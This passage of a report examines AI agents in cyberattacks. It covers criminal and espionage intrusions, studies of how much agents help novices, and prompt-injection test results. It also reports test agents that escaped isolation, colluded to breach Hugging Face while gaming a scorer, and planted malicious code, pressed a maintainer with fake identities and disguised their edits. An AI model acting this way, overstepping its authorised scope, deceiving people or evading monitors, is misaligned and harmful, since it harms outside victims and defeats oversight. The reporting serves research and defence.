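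Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the attack in August and referred to a new type of AI-derived threat, according to Al-Monitor (2026). The detailed account of what the agents decided comes from the Israeli security company Dream, which analysed an archive of the attackers' files. No other company had published an analysis of that archive when Tenable wrote its report.

The attack on Thailand's Ministry of Finance came to light because the attackers left their own server open. *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* (Hunt.io and Diachenko, 2026) examines 585 files that the server exposed between 9 and 13 July. The files included stolen credentials, attack code written for the ministry's systems, and logs from the agent, Hermes. The operator had switched Hermes to a mode that runs risky commands without asking for approval.

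The logs show the agent exploring the ministry's machines, looking for ways to gain greater privileges and searching files. Hunt.io and Diachenko concluded that Hermes had largely driven the attack. But the five log files they describe in detail cover only exploration from inside the network. They do not show how the attackers first got in, or whether a person or a model wrote the attack code. The absence of approval prompts also does not show that nobody was watching. Other logs indicate that the operator told the agent to search a particular collection of documents and personnel records.

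Hunt.io and Diachenko found no evidence that the files had left the network. The ministry has not publicly acknowledged the attack, according to The Record's *Hackers used autonomous AI agent to spy on Thailand's finance ministry*. Thai cybersecurity officials announced stronger defences against AI agents soon after the report came out, without mentioning it.

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, recovered a long session from 7 May in which a third Hermes user's agent picked a known flaw, listed 84 systems that might have it and found one that did. The researchers recovered no instructions from the user after the initial task. But according to Tenable, the user's confirmed successes came from manual attacks, which stole data from three targets and gained the ability to run commands on 11 others.

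### Who did what

The table sets out the four main cases by phase. "Unknown" means that the published investigations do not establish who did the work.

| Phase | Espionage campaign, 2025 | JadePuffer, June 2026 | Taiwan, July 2026 | Thailand, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target | Person | Person | Person at first; agents chose further systems | Probably a person |
| Preparing the attack | Person built the software around the agents | Person set up the servers | Person assembled the software | Person set up the agent and turned off approvals |
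| Getting in | Agent, after a person approved | Agent on the first machine; person apparently supplied the credential for the second | Agents | Unknown |
| Spreading | Agent; person authorised access to sensitive systems | Agent | Agents | Agent explored; person gave at least one specific instruction |
| Stealing or damaging data | Agent copied and sorted; person decided what to take | Agent encrypted and deleted; theft unproven | Agents copied records | No evidence of theft |
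| Using the results | Person, probably with other teams | Agent left a ransom note; no payment reported | Unknown | Unknown |

Agents did the most in the middle of these attacks, where the work is trying many things and reading the results. This fits the tests in the previous section, in which agents started inside a simulated network and spread through it well. People did more at the beginning. It is harder to judge how much agents did at the end, partly because investigators usually can't track stolen data once it leaves the victim's network.

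Each of the four accounts could also miss a person whose work fell outside the evidence the company had. Anthropic saw the requests to its model, Sysdig saw what reached the machines under attack, and Dream and Hunt.io worked from the attackers' files. All four companies sell AI models or security services, so a dramatic account of AI attacks may help their business. The records of individual actions, such as JadePuffer's timed corrections, deserve more confidence than broad labels like "end to end".

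The Hugging Face incident in July, which a later section covers, went further in one respect. OpenAI's agents carried out the intrusion even though nobody had meant to attack the victim.

### Shells, browsers and the graphical desktop

All four attacks ran mainly through shells and code. Intruders have the same reasons as administrators to prefer typed commands. The espionage group used Claude Code. The group that breached nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026 used both Claude Code and ChatGPT, according to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*. JadePuffer sent code straight to its victim's machines, and Hermes used commands in the Thailand attack.

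Some attackers have automated web browsers, but this is not good evidence that they used agents of the kind OSWorld tests, which find a button in a screenshot and click it. The agents in the 2025 espionage campaign used a browser tool to examine their targets, and the Russian group in Anthropic's September report used browsers without a visible window to operate victims' WhatsApp accounts. Software can control a browser through the text and structure of a page, without screenshots.

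The nearest confirmed example is PromptSpy, Android phone malware that the security company ESET reported in February 2026. It uses Google's Gemini to work out how to operate the phone's interface. ESET called it the first known Android malware to use generative AI in this way, though criminals had already used simpler image recognition to find and click on advertisements for fraud. PromptSpy gives an attacker remote access to the phone, but Gemini only reads the interface and helps the malware stay on the device. The OECD's *Android Malware 'PromptSpy' Uses Google's Gemini AI for Persistence and Remote Access* (2026) described it as a proof of concept with limited evidence of use against real victims.

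None of these investigations documents an attacker using an agent to run an intrusion through a desktop's windows, mouse and keyboard. The OSWorld scores show that agents can operate a desktop this way, so attackers probably prefer the shell because it is more convenient. Investigators may also have missed some cases, because code sent to a server leaves distinctive records, while an agent that clicks through a bank's website from an ordinary desktop may look much like a customer.

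## Do agents let less skilled people carry out attacks?

Agents now let people with little technical skill break into poorly protected systems. There is much less evidence that they can use agents to enter well-defended networks, avoid detection or make money from what they steal.

### The barriers an attacker faces

Someone who wants to extort money from a regional accountancy firm needs more than a way into its network. The main barriers are:

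- Knowledge: how to find a weakness, exploit it and move around inside.
- Labour: the work itself, such as checking thousands of machines or reading stolen files.
- Time: finishing before the firm repairs the weakness or notices the intruder.
- Money: paying for servers, tools and AI.
- Accomplices: finding people with the skills the attacker lacks, and trusting them.
- Staying hidden: from the firm during the attack and from the police afterwards.
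- Profit: turning access or data into money the attacker can spend.

### Knowledge

In the clearest case of agents making up for an attacker's missing knowledge, the attacker ran his agents on somebody else's server. The server's owner discovered him, copied his working directory and gave it to the security researchers at OALABS, who published their analysis in June 2026. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* reports that the directory held more than 1,000 agent sessions, which documented breaches of at least 14 companies.

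The attacker relied mostly on Claude Code, and his instructions were often vague. Claude found services a company had exposed to the internet, identified possible flaws, wrote exploits, checked that they worked and collected data. OALABS concluded that the agent supplied much of the technical ability he appeared to lack. His beginner's mistakes in hiding his identity also suggest inexperience. His short instructions alone would be weak evidence of that, since an expert in a hurry might write them too.

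AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking attacker, probably one person or a very small group, who had low to medium technical skill and used AI. Companies use FortiGate devices to protect their networks, and between 11 January and 18 February 2026 the attacker got into more than 600 of them in more than 55 countries. The attacker got in through weak passwords on login pages that the owners had left open to the internet, without exploiting any flaws in the devices. In some victims' networks, the attacker then copied the full database of user credentials.

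The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to plan these attacks and write the tools. The plans were technically accurate, but the attacker could not adapt them when a network differed from what the plan assumed, or work out why an exploit had failed. The attacker's notes record repeated failures against machines with up-to-date software, and the attacker generally moved on to easier victims. An agent that reads error messages and tries again, as JadePuffer's did, might have overcome some of these problems, but it would still have faced up-to-date software.

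Talos, the security research group of the networking company Cisco, examined a larger collection of attackers' records in August 2026. The records were mainly prompt logs left on machines that ran Claude Code, Codex, Cursor or Gemini. Talos found that an attacker's existing skill largely determined what they achieved with AI. Novices could build things that technically worked, but could not improve them much.

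One of these novices wanted a tool for flooding websites with traffic and seemed to understand little about programming. The model built it, but increasingly refused to help as the purpose became obvious, so the novice had to argue with it over every repair. Another person knew the bulk-email business well but not software development, and had AI build a platform for emailing tens of millions of addresses. The platform's messages failed a standard check of the sender's identity throughout the recorded period, and Gmail began limiting them. The AI spent much of its time repairing faults it had introduced.

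A third attacker, whom Talos rates as a novice-to-intermediate programmer but a more capable operator, used AI to turn public research on a known flaw into an automated system for stealing credentials. Its target list held 9,180 machines, and the recovered files contained data from 54 of them. That 0.6% success rate is enough for an attacker who doesn't care which companies they rob. A toolkit called Hephaestus, which divided the work among more than a dozen specialised agents, ran several campaigns over a period of months and could handle every step from choosing a way in to securing lasting access without human involvement.

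Talos does not say how many logs or attackers it studied. It gives session counts for some cases, such as five for the email platform and 64 for a Brazilian operator whose work may have been partly legitimate. Most of the people it explicitly rates are novices or intermediates, so it gives less detailed evidence for its conclusion about experts. Talos also judged skill largely from the same records that show the results, so an attacker whose project keeps breaking will tend to look like a novice.

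### Labour, time and money

Agents have probably reduced the labour an attack takes more than they have lowered any other barrier. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code in a campaign of data theft and extortion. In about a month, the campaign potentially affected at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. Claude scanned thousands of remote-access systems, helped break into networks, sorted the stolen records, analysed victims' finances to suggest how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. The demands were usually between $75,000 and $500,000, but occasionally higher.

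Anthropic concluded that a single operator could now have the impact of a criminal team. But the operator in this case had given Claude a file of preferred methods, which suggests some prior knowledge of intrusions. The case is therefore better evidence that an agent can replace a team's labour than that it can replace an attacker's expertise. In the same report, Anthropic says that people with few technical skills had used AI to develop ransomware, which would previously have taken years of training.

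Agents also save attackers time. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes an attacker who went from one stolen developer credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Speed matters most when attackers are racing to exploit a newly disclosed flaw.

Attackers need little money, partly because they also steal their access to AI. The attacker in the OALABS case used a copy of Claude Code stolen from a software developer and kept other stolen copies in storage. In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist (someone who attacks computers for political reasons) ran a month-long campaign against European political parties and media entirely on stolen API keys. These keys give software paid access to a model, so the key's owner pays the bill and the activity appears under the owner's name.

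### Accomplices, secrecy and profit

An agent can do the work of a programmer, an analyst or a translator, so an attacker needs fewer accomplices. But criminals could already hire most of this help. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) studied AI use in the criminal underground, using a collection of more than 100 million forum posts and chat messages spanning over 15 years. They describe a mature market that rents out tools and provides customer support. Low-skilled people found AI coding tools of little use compared with the ready-made scripts already circulating. Newcomers also valued the company and sense of belonging they got from learning from other criminals, which a chatbot does not provide.

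Less skilled attackers have done worse at staying hidden. An agent can help with secrecy, but the attacker has to know what needs hiding. The attacker in the OALABS case asked Claude to help edit his CV, which contained his full name, location and education. He later confirmed his home internet address to the agent, and the researchers believe they know roughly who and where he is. The attacker in the AWS case left plans, stolen credentials and victims' data unencrypted on a server that anyone could reach. Skilled attackers have used agents to hide better. The Russian espionage group in Anthropic's September report had agents test whether security products could detect its malware and rebuild any that was detected.

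Making money from an attack may be the hardest part for a novice. In the OALABS case, Claude wrote reports for the attacker estimating what each victim's data was worth. Claude refused nine requests and Codex one in more than 1,000 sessions, mostly at this stage, when the requests no longer resembled a security test. The attacker eventually got a list of ways to make money, but nothing in the logs confirms that he made any.

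Anthropic's account of the 2025 extortion campaign likewise describes the demands but does not report any payments. Talos did find one attacker with a confirmed income, who mined cryptocurrency on other people's machines, with as many as 582 connected at once. That attacker used AI throughout their server work, but the recovered conversations do not connect it to the mining tools.

### Measuring uplift

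Uplift is how much more a person achieves with an agent than the same kind of person achieves without it. If success means completing a particular attack, it is a difference between two probabilities:

*U* = *P*(success with an agent) − *P*(success without an agent)

Uplift is the increase in novices' success rate when they use an agent. If 30% of novices complete an attack with an agent and 10% complete it without one, the uplift is 20 percentage points. Anthropic defines uplift more loosely, as the extra harm that AI makes possible, and looks for it in an attack's speed, scale and depth.

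The best way to measure *U* is to randomly assign people to work with or without AI. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) did this for the research organisation RAND, at the request of the UK's AISI, in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people, some novices and others with technical backgrounds, attempted security challenges that included three complete attack chains. About half could use models such as GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

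Access to AI raised the completion rate on the easiest chain by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. Most of the uplift estimates for complete chains were not statistically significant, so chance could explain them. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. Novices benefited most on the opening questions, which suggests that AI helped them start an attack more than it helped them complete one. Refusals also slowed people down. Half of the participants with AI were refused at least once, and 40% of those refused had to follow up three or more times.

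Those participants used AI as a chatbot. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to an agent, Claude Code, with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and people stepped in only when a process got stuck.

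If almost no novice could complete the harder chains before, and anyone who can install Claude Code can complete them now, the uplift on those chains is close to 100 percentage points. The follow-up does not quite establish this, because researchers ran the agent, and a novice might give it worse instructions or stop it too early. The challenges also had no defenders. Even so, the difference is large enough to make the 2025 trial a poor guide to what a novice can do with an agent.

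Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, tested people working with an agent on a more open-ended task. They recruited 40 participants for a penetration test, which is an authorised attack meant to find weaknesses, and paired them mainly by experience. They randomly chose one member of each pair to have access to Claude Code, running a DeepSeek model. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical copy of the network.

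| Result | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| People who got into the internal network | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Average number of valid findings | 5.6 | 15.3 |
| Average score, weighted by severity | 26.75 | 65.95 |
| Highest individual score | 158 | 135 |
| People who strayed outside the permitted targets | 2 of 20 | 15 of 20 |

The uplift for getting into the internal network was 50 percentage points. The agent working alone scored 76, better than the average person in either group, but did not get past the outer part of the network. Yu and colleagues ran it alone only once, so this may have been bad luck. Still, people told the agent what to do next in nearly half of their 1,131 interventions, and this guidance probably helped some of them get further than the agent did alone.

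The person with the highest score had no AI. People with the agent made 505 attempts on forbidden targets, compared with 8 by the group without it. Criminals have no list of permitted targets to follow, but careless probing gives defenders more chances to notice an intruder.

Competition results suggest that, by one measure, weaker teams gain more from AI agents than stronger teams do. In a contest described in Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, about 73% of 120 teams using AI agents finished at least one challenge, compared with 46% of 958 human teams. AI teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the human rate overall, but at 1.69 times the human rate among the top 5%. This was not a controlled trial, so the teams that used agents may have differed from the rest in other ways.

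Ratios like these can also mislead, because whether agents help novices or experts more can depend on whether one compares ratios or percentage-point gains. Suppose AI raises an average team's success rate from 10% to 32% and a top team's from 50% to 84.5%. The average team's rate is 3.2 times what it was and the top team's only 1.69 times, but the top team has gained 34.5 percentage points and the average team 22.

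How much AI helps less skilled people also depends on the task. EURECOM (2025), a French research institute, studied reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. It reported that novices with AI understood programs as well as experts did. AI was least useful for finding vulnerabilities, because false alarms reduced both trust and performance.

### Why case reports cannot measure uplift

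A case report describes someone who succeeded with an agent. Calculating *U* also requires knowing how many similar people failed with an agent and how many would have succeeded without one. Neither figure is available for any of the attackers described above. AWS judged that its attacker's campaign would once have needed a much larger and more skilled team. That is an informed opinion rather than a measurement, and criminals were guessing weak passwords on a large scale long before they had language models.

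The attackers in these reports are also an unusual sample. OALABS and AWS could study their attackers because the attackers had been careless, and Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* reports that Talos said its logs came from the same kind of mistake. Careful attackers seldom leave their logs where researchers can find them. If careful attackers are also more skilled, the published cases make novices look more common among attackers who use AI than they are, and make AI-assisted attacks look clumsier. AI companies can see activity on their own services, but Anthropic has published only a selection of its cases.

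### Has the skill floor collapsed?

The argument that the skill barrier has collapsed rests on how quickly AI has improved. In January 2026, RAND's participants were still failing its harder challenges with a chatbot's help, and by April an agent could solve all of them with almost no guidance. Anthropic argued in September that AI had collapsed the gap in labour and tools between state-sponsored groups and individuals. It pointed to a lone hacktivist, several criminals and a state spy, who had each attacked many victims in ways that would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. On this view, the Talos logs of clumsy novices reflect older models and will soon be out of date.

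Some of Anthropic's examples fit that argument poorly, because the people involved were not novices. Two members of a Chinese-speaking group that used agents to find new flaws in security products were computing undergraduates. One of them had interned at a security company and was applying for an offensive operations job at another.

A rival view is that agents mainly multiply the skill a person already has. An expert can tell when an agent's approach won't work and which findings are worth pursuing. A novice can only tell it to try harder, as some people in the Talos logs repeatedly did. The experiment by Yu and colleagues partly supports this view, because people working with the agent got into the internal network and the agent alone did not. But it did not compare novices with experts, and a better agent needs less direction. RAND's agent needed hardly any, though its targets were simpler.

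Hughes and colleagues make the best case that the main limits lie outside the technical work. They argue that technical skill plays a fairly small part in running a criminal business. Administration, managing customers and cashing out matter more, and law enforcement makes all of them harder. A novice who could already buy an exploit gains little from an agent that writes one. They did find AI changing criminal businesses that were already heavily automated, such as fake social media accounts and some romance scams.

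Their evidence has two gaps. They published in March 2026, before several of the attacks and models described in this section, and they studied the low-level criminal underground, not governments or serious organised crime. Spies do not need to sell what they steal, and a hacktivist may only want to embarrass someone. An attack can also harm victims without earning the attacker anything. In the OALABS case, at least 14 companies lost control of their data, whether or not anyone paid for it.

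These views are partly compatible. Agents seem to have greatly reduced the skill needed to attack weak targets, while experience still helps on harder ones and profit remains difficult. How much each limit matters is still an open question, and better evidence could help to settle it:

| View | Expected result in a trial with current agents | Expected change in crime |
|---|---|---|
| The skill floor has collapsed | Novices with agents do almost as well as experts with agents | Many more first-time attackers break into systems |
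| Agents mainly multiply skill | Experts gain more percentage points than novices, especially on hard targets | Established attackers reach more victims |
| The main limits lie elsewhere | Agents add little for people who already have ready-made tools | Break-ins rise much faster than criminals' income |

Such a trial would need to include both novices and experts, and randomly give each participant an agent, ready-made criminal tools, or neither. The ready-made tools are an important comparison because novices can already get them. The network would also need defenders who can detect and respond to an intruder, so that the trial measures whether participants can stay hidden as well as whether they can break in. Researchers cannot ask volunteers to collect a ransom, so evidence about profit will have to come from payment records, insurance claims and prosecutions.

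## Have agents attacked outside systems without being asked to?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems without being asked. Anthropic and the UK's AISI soon disclosed similar cases. All these cases began as cybersecurity tests in which the agents had a permitted target and ran without the developers' usual filters against misuse.

### The Hugging Face incident

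OpenAI was running ExploitGym, the benchmark of known software flaws described earlier, on tens of thousands of agents at once. It had meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another, but some got past both limits. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 went on to attack the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

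These counts come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use.

The agents were trying to pass their test. Many had been assigned flaws that nobody could exploit in the required way, so they looked for a way to cheat. Within hours they had worked out the secret values that would prove success. But after reading the ExploitGym paper, they concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained those values. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting what they already had. Instead they spent days trying to get past the check they expected, and broke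 into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the scoring worked. Early news coverage, including *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), described the aim as stealing the answers, but METR's account of the aim is based on the agents' written reasoning.

On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. By the next afternoon, agents were running their own code on the company's servers and spreading through its network, where they reached private database records and software projects. More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board joined in. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, for reasons METR could not determine, and on 13 July Hugging Face shut out the rest. The agents had not found a general way to fool the scorer. In its first disclosure, Hugging Face said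 the intruder had accessed several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, and that it had found no changes to its public models.

OpenAI had already had a warning on 4 July, when heavy traffic from agents caused an outage in one of its internal systems. The company paused some evaluations while it fixed a weakness that had given agents administrator access, then restarted them on 7 July. Stephen Casper, a Harvard researcher interviewed by Stokel-Walker, thought OpenAI had not isolated or monitored the agents particularly well.

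METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts to review, many of them millions of tokens long. They had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, do most of the reading, and could not rule out that it had misled them. The counts and dates are therefore more reliable than the account of the agents' motives.

### The UK test

The UK case began on 25 July, during a test that gave seven models a challenge on simulated networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

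In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in software that other people would install, which is known as a supply-chain attack. It submitted the code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to press the maintainer, who approves changes, into accepting it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty".

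AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, which meant Mythos 5 did not have to escape to reach outside systems. AISI had not told them to leave those systems alone. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine and stopped every run within about an hour. In some runs, faulty instructions had made the task look impossible within the rules, but agents also overstepped in some runs where they had what they needed to complete it.

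### Replaying the attack

During the attack, Mythos 5 referred to the maintainer as a character in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the attack in a simulation to find out whether this explained its behaviour (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, 2026). They restarted the model just before it submitted the malicious code and gave it a summary of its earlier work. They then added to the summary evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test.

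With 16 such additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays. When the summary also told it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25. Yet when the researchers asked it directly, with only about four additions it said more than half the time that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Of the other six models in the comparison, five also attacked in situations where they had said an attack would do harm, while Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked.

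Mythos 5's arguments that the maintainer was fictional were poor. It cited the date, 2026, as a sign of an artificial environment, although the model came out in June 2026. It also cited the maintainer's use of AI coding tools, which are common among real programmers. The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid argument and call the pattern "motivated reasoning", because every one favoured the conclusion that let the attack go ahead.

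The replays only approximate the incident. They took place in a simulation, and users normally set limits in their instructions rather than in a summary of earlier work.

### Anthropic's other incidents

Anthropic has disclosed four more incidents, involving seven test runs by four Claude models. The agent was told each time that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

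- Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the main public library of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the agent used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into outsiders' accounts, but stopped once it concluded that they were real.
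- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abandon its task.

Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It later found the fourth in a set of transcripts that the search had missed, then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite incidents with models from Meta and Google.

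### Following the reward or ignoring the limits?

Experts disagree about what the Hugging Face attack shows. "It was asked to do something, and it did it," the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward told Stokel-Walker. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, said that hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to do the task, though he did not suggest that the agents had malicious goals of their own.

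The agents were still working on their assigned tests, which fits Woodward's reading. Impossible tasks gave them a reason to look for other ways to complete them. OpenAI had also trained its agents to collaborate in certain cases, which may be why so many accepted assignments from one another. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured models whose reasoning reaches whatever conclusion lets them finish the task.

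But when Anthropic examined its own training, it found no single cause. Biased reasoning appeared during reinforcement learning but did not become more common as training went on, which is some evidence that the rewards did not directly cause it.

The best evidence that agents recognised a limit and crossed it comes from the Hugging Face case. The agents were instructed to use only the specified flaw. METR found that agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but joined because it might help the group. At least a fifth of the agents also showed an interest in falsifying the records of their own work. Those that gave a reason said it was to deceive the automatic scorer, not people.

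Mythos 5 is harder to judge because its reasoning kept describing the targets as simulated. In July, Anthropic took such statements largely at face value and called its first three incidents closer to operational failures, but it withdrew that judgement in September. In Anthropic's replays, stronger hints that the internet was real made Mythos 5 acknowledge possible harm more often but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The model also acknowledged possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

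Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but assumed it had permission to attack. It attacked much less often in replays that included signs that it did not have permission.

Rewards may explain why the agents persisted, but not whether they recognised the limits. Many of the Hugging Face agents did recognise them, according to what they wrote. Mythos 5 seems to have discounted the evidence that it was doing wrong, rather than concluding that it was and carrying on anyway. Clearly stating what is off limits would probably have stopped Opus 4.7, but the replays suggest that this would not always stop Mythos 5.

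### OpenAI's later tests

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test that gives an agent a difficult or impossible security task and records whether it goes beyond the authorised target. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the target in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. On the computer-use safety test mentioned earlier, adding an automatic review of the agent's actions cut Sol's rate of bad outcomes from 22.0% to 4.3%. Replacing Sol with Astra instead cut the rate to 2.4%.

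AISI's tests suggest the opposite. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) put OpenAI's models in simulated security challenges where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. They counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outside software project. Järviniemi and colleagues later repeated the test with more models.

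| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Went beyond the authorised target (OpenAI) | 48% | 0% |
| Bad outcomes in computer use (OpenAI) | 22.0% | 2.4% |
| The same, with automatic review (OpenAI) | 4.3% | 1.8% |
| Tried to deliver malicious code (Souly and colleagues) | 6% | 29% |
| Tried to deliver malicious code (Järviniemi and colleagues) | 7% | 32% |

In the repeat, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs and Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%. Three newer Claude models did so in 1% or less.

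Part of the conflict may come from how the tests' limits are worded. Astra attacked outside systems in 26 of 50 runs across the ten scenarios most likely to provoke it. When Souly and colleagues added a sentence saying that anything not listed was out of scope, the count fell to 4 of 49. Astra also asked for permission in 82% of runs in those ten scenarios. The only reply was an automatic message telling it to use its best judgement, which it treated as approval in 44% of runs.

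A model may also behave differently if it detects the test. Astra's reasoning correctly described the results of its actions as fabricated in 89% of the runs that Järviniemi and colleagues examined, and it might be more careful on a real network. Detecting a test could also make a model look safer than it is. The newer Claude models often raised the possibility that someone was testing their conduct, while Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs, so the newer models' better scores may partly reflect better detection of tests.

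An agent that scores zero in testing may also still fail on rare occasions. If it never oversteps in *n* independent runs, its true rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. After 300 clean runs, that upper limit is 1%. At that rate, about 200 of 20,000 agents would overstep if each ran once.

Agents that can communicate also influence one another. At Hugging Face, hundreds of agents changed what they were doing within hours of a discovery by one agent. A test that runs each agent alone would never produce this effect.

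Researchers also rely heavily on models' written reasoning to explain incidents like these. OpenAI found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than Sol's in tests where it asked the models to evade monitoring. When Anthropic tried its new reasoning monitors on the Mythos 5 package incident, the monitors missed it because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

### What this means for deliberate misuse

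In the criminal and espionage cases described earlier, people prepared the attacks and chose, or probably chose, the first victim. No person chose Hugging Face as a victim or prepared the attack on it. OpenAI set its agents a test unrelated to the company, and the agents picked the victim, found a way in, spread through the network and divided up the work over several days. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others. Someone who wanted such an attack and had similar agents and resources would not need to direct its steps.

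Few attackers have the resources used in the Hugging Face attack. It relied mostly on an unreleased model, which OpenAI has since deactivated, and some of the agents had budgets large enough to run for days. METR thought OpenAI's usual filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, and Anthropic found that the filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked its three main incidents. The package attack took far fewer resources, since a single Mythos 5 agent carried it out, but that agent also ran without filters.

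The agents also wasted much of their effort. At Hugging Face they overwrote one another's work and pursued a check that did not exist. An attacker with a clear goal might avoid some of that waste, but an alert maintainer like the one who stopped Mythos 5 would still be an obstacle.

The tests of harmful requests described earlier don't cover incidents like these, in which the agents all started with a permitted task and the harm began hours or days later. A safeguard that examined only the original request would have let them all proceed.

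## Can an outsider take over someone else's agent?

An outsider can sometimes take control of another person's agent by putting text where the agent will read it. This attack, called prompt injection, doesn't require a password or a flaw in the user's software. In tests published in September 2026, the most resistant agents ignored nearly all such text, but attackers who can try many times or target many agents at once may still succeed.

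### How text becomes an instruction

The harness sends the model the whole history in every round, so the user's request, the developer's standing instructions, a web page and a stranger's email all arrive in one stream of tokens. The harness can label each part with its source, but the model receives those labels as input too. Nothing in this mechanism forces the model to obey one part and treat another only as information, so the model has to determine which text has authority.

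Suppose a user asks an agent to copy a recipe from a website into a document, and the bottom of the page has an instruction for AI agents to change the document's font. The agent should ignore the instruction because the website has no authority over the user's document. If the agent mistakes the instruction for part of its task, it will change the font, and the user may never find out why.

An agent cannot ignore every instruction it finds in outside text, because a user may ask it to install a program by following the steps on a website, or to do whatever a colleague asked for in an email. In such cases the user has given some authority to the outside text, and the agent has to determine how much.

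A hijacked chatbot can mislead its user, but a hijacked agent can also use the user's logins, files and permission to run programs. Anthropic points out that an agent in a browser can visit web addresses, fill in forms, click buttons and download files, all of which are useful to an attacker. It also explains that one email sent to a thousand inboxes can reach every agent that summarises them, so the attacker doesn't need to choose a victim.

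Training a model to refuse harmful requests helps only when the action looks harmful. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which the user asks for a summary of urgent emails. The attacker's text gets the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Marking an email as read is an ordinary action, and the user sees a normal-looking summary.

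### What the tests measured

*RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) connected an Ubuntu virtual machine to private copies of a forum, a chat service and a file-sharing site. Its 864 tests paired each of nine ordinary jobs, such as installing software, with each of 24 harmful goals, in four variations. The attacker could write only where any user could, for example in a forum comment. A script checked whether the harm had occurred, and an attack counted as successful if it worked in at least one of three runs.

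Attacks succeeded in 66.2% of tests against GPT-4o, 42.9% against the computer-use version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 7.6% against OpenAI's Operator. GPT-4o tried to carry out the harmful goal in 92.5% of tests, so some attacks failed only because it lacked the skill to complete them. More capable agents were less likely to fail this way. On 50 of the riskiest tests, run from the start of the user's task, the success rate was 50% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 60% against Sonnet 4.5 and 83% against Opus 4.5. It fell back to 50% against Opus 4.6, which recognised the attack in 25 of the 50 tests, compared with three for Opus 4.5.

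Dziemian and colleagues collected their attacks in a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with AI developers and the British and American government institutes for AI testing. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent also hid it from the user. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When agents used graphical interfaces, the average success rate was 3.1%, but the rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro was 16.2%.

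Claude Opus 4.5 therefore appears both as the most resistant model in one study and as the least resistant in part of another. The tests counted different things:

| Test of Claude Opus 4.5 | Successful attacks | Counted out of |
|---|---|---|
| Public competition | 0.5% | All attempts, including poor ones |
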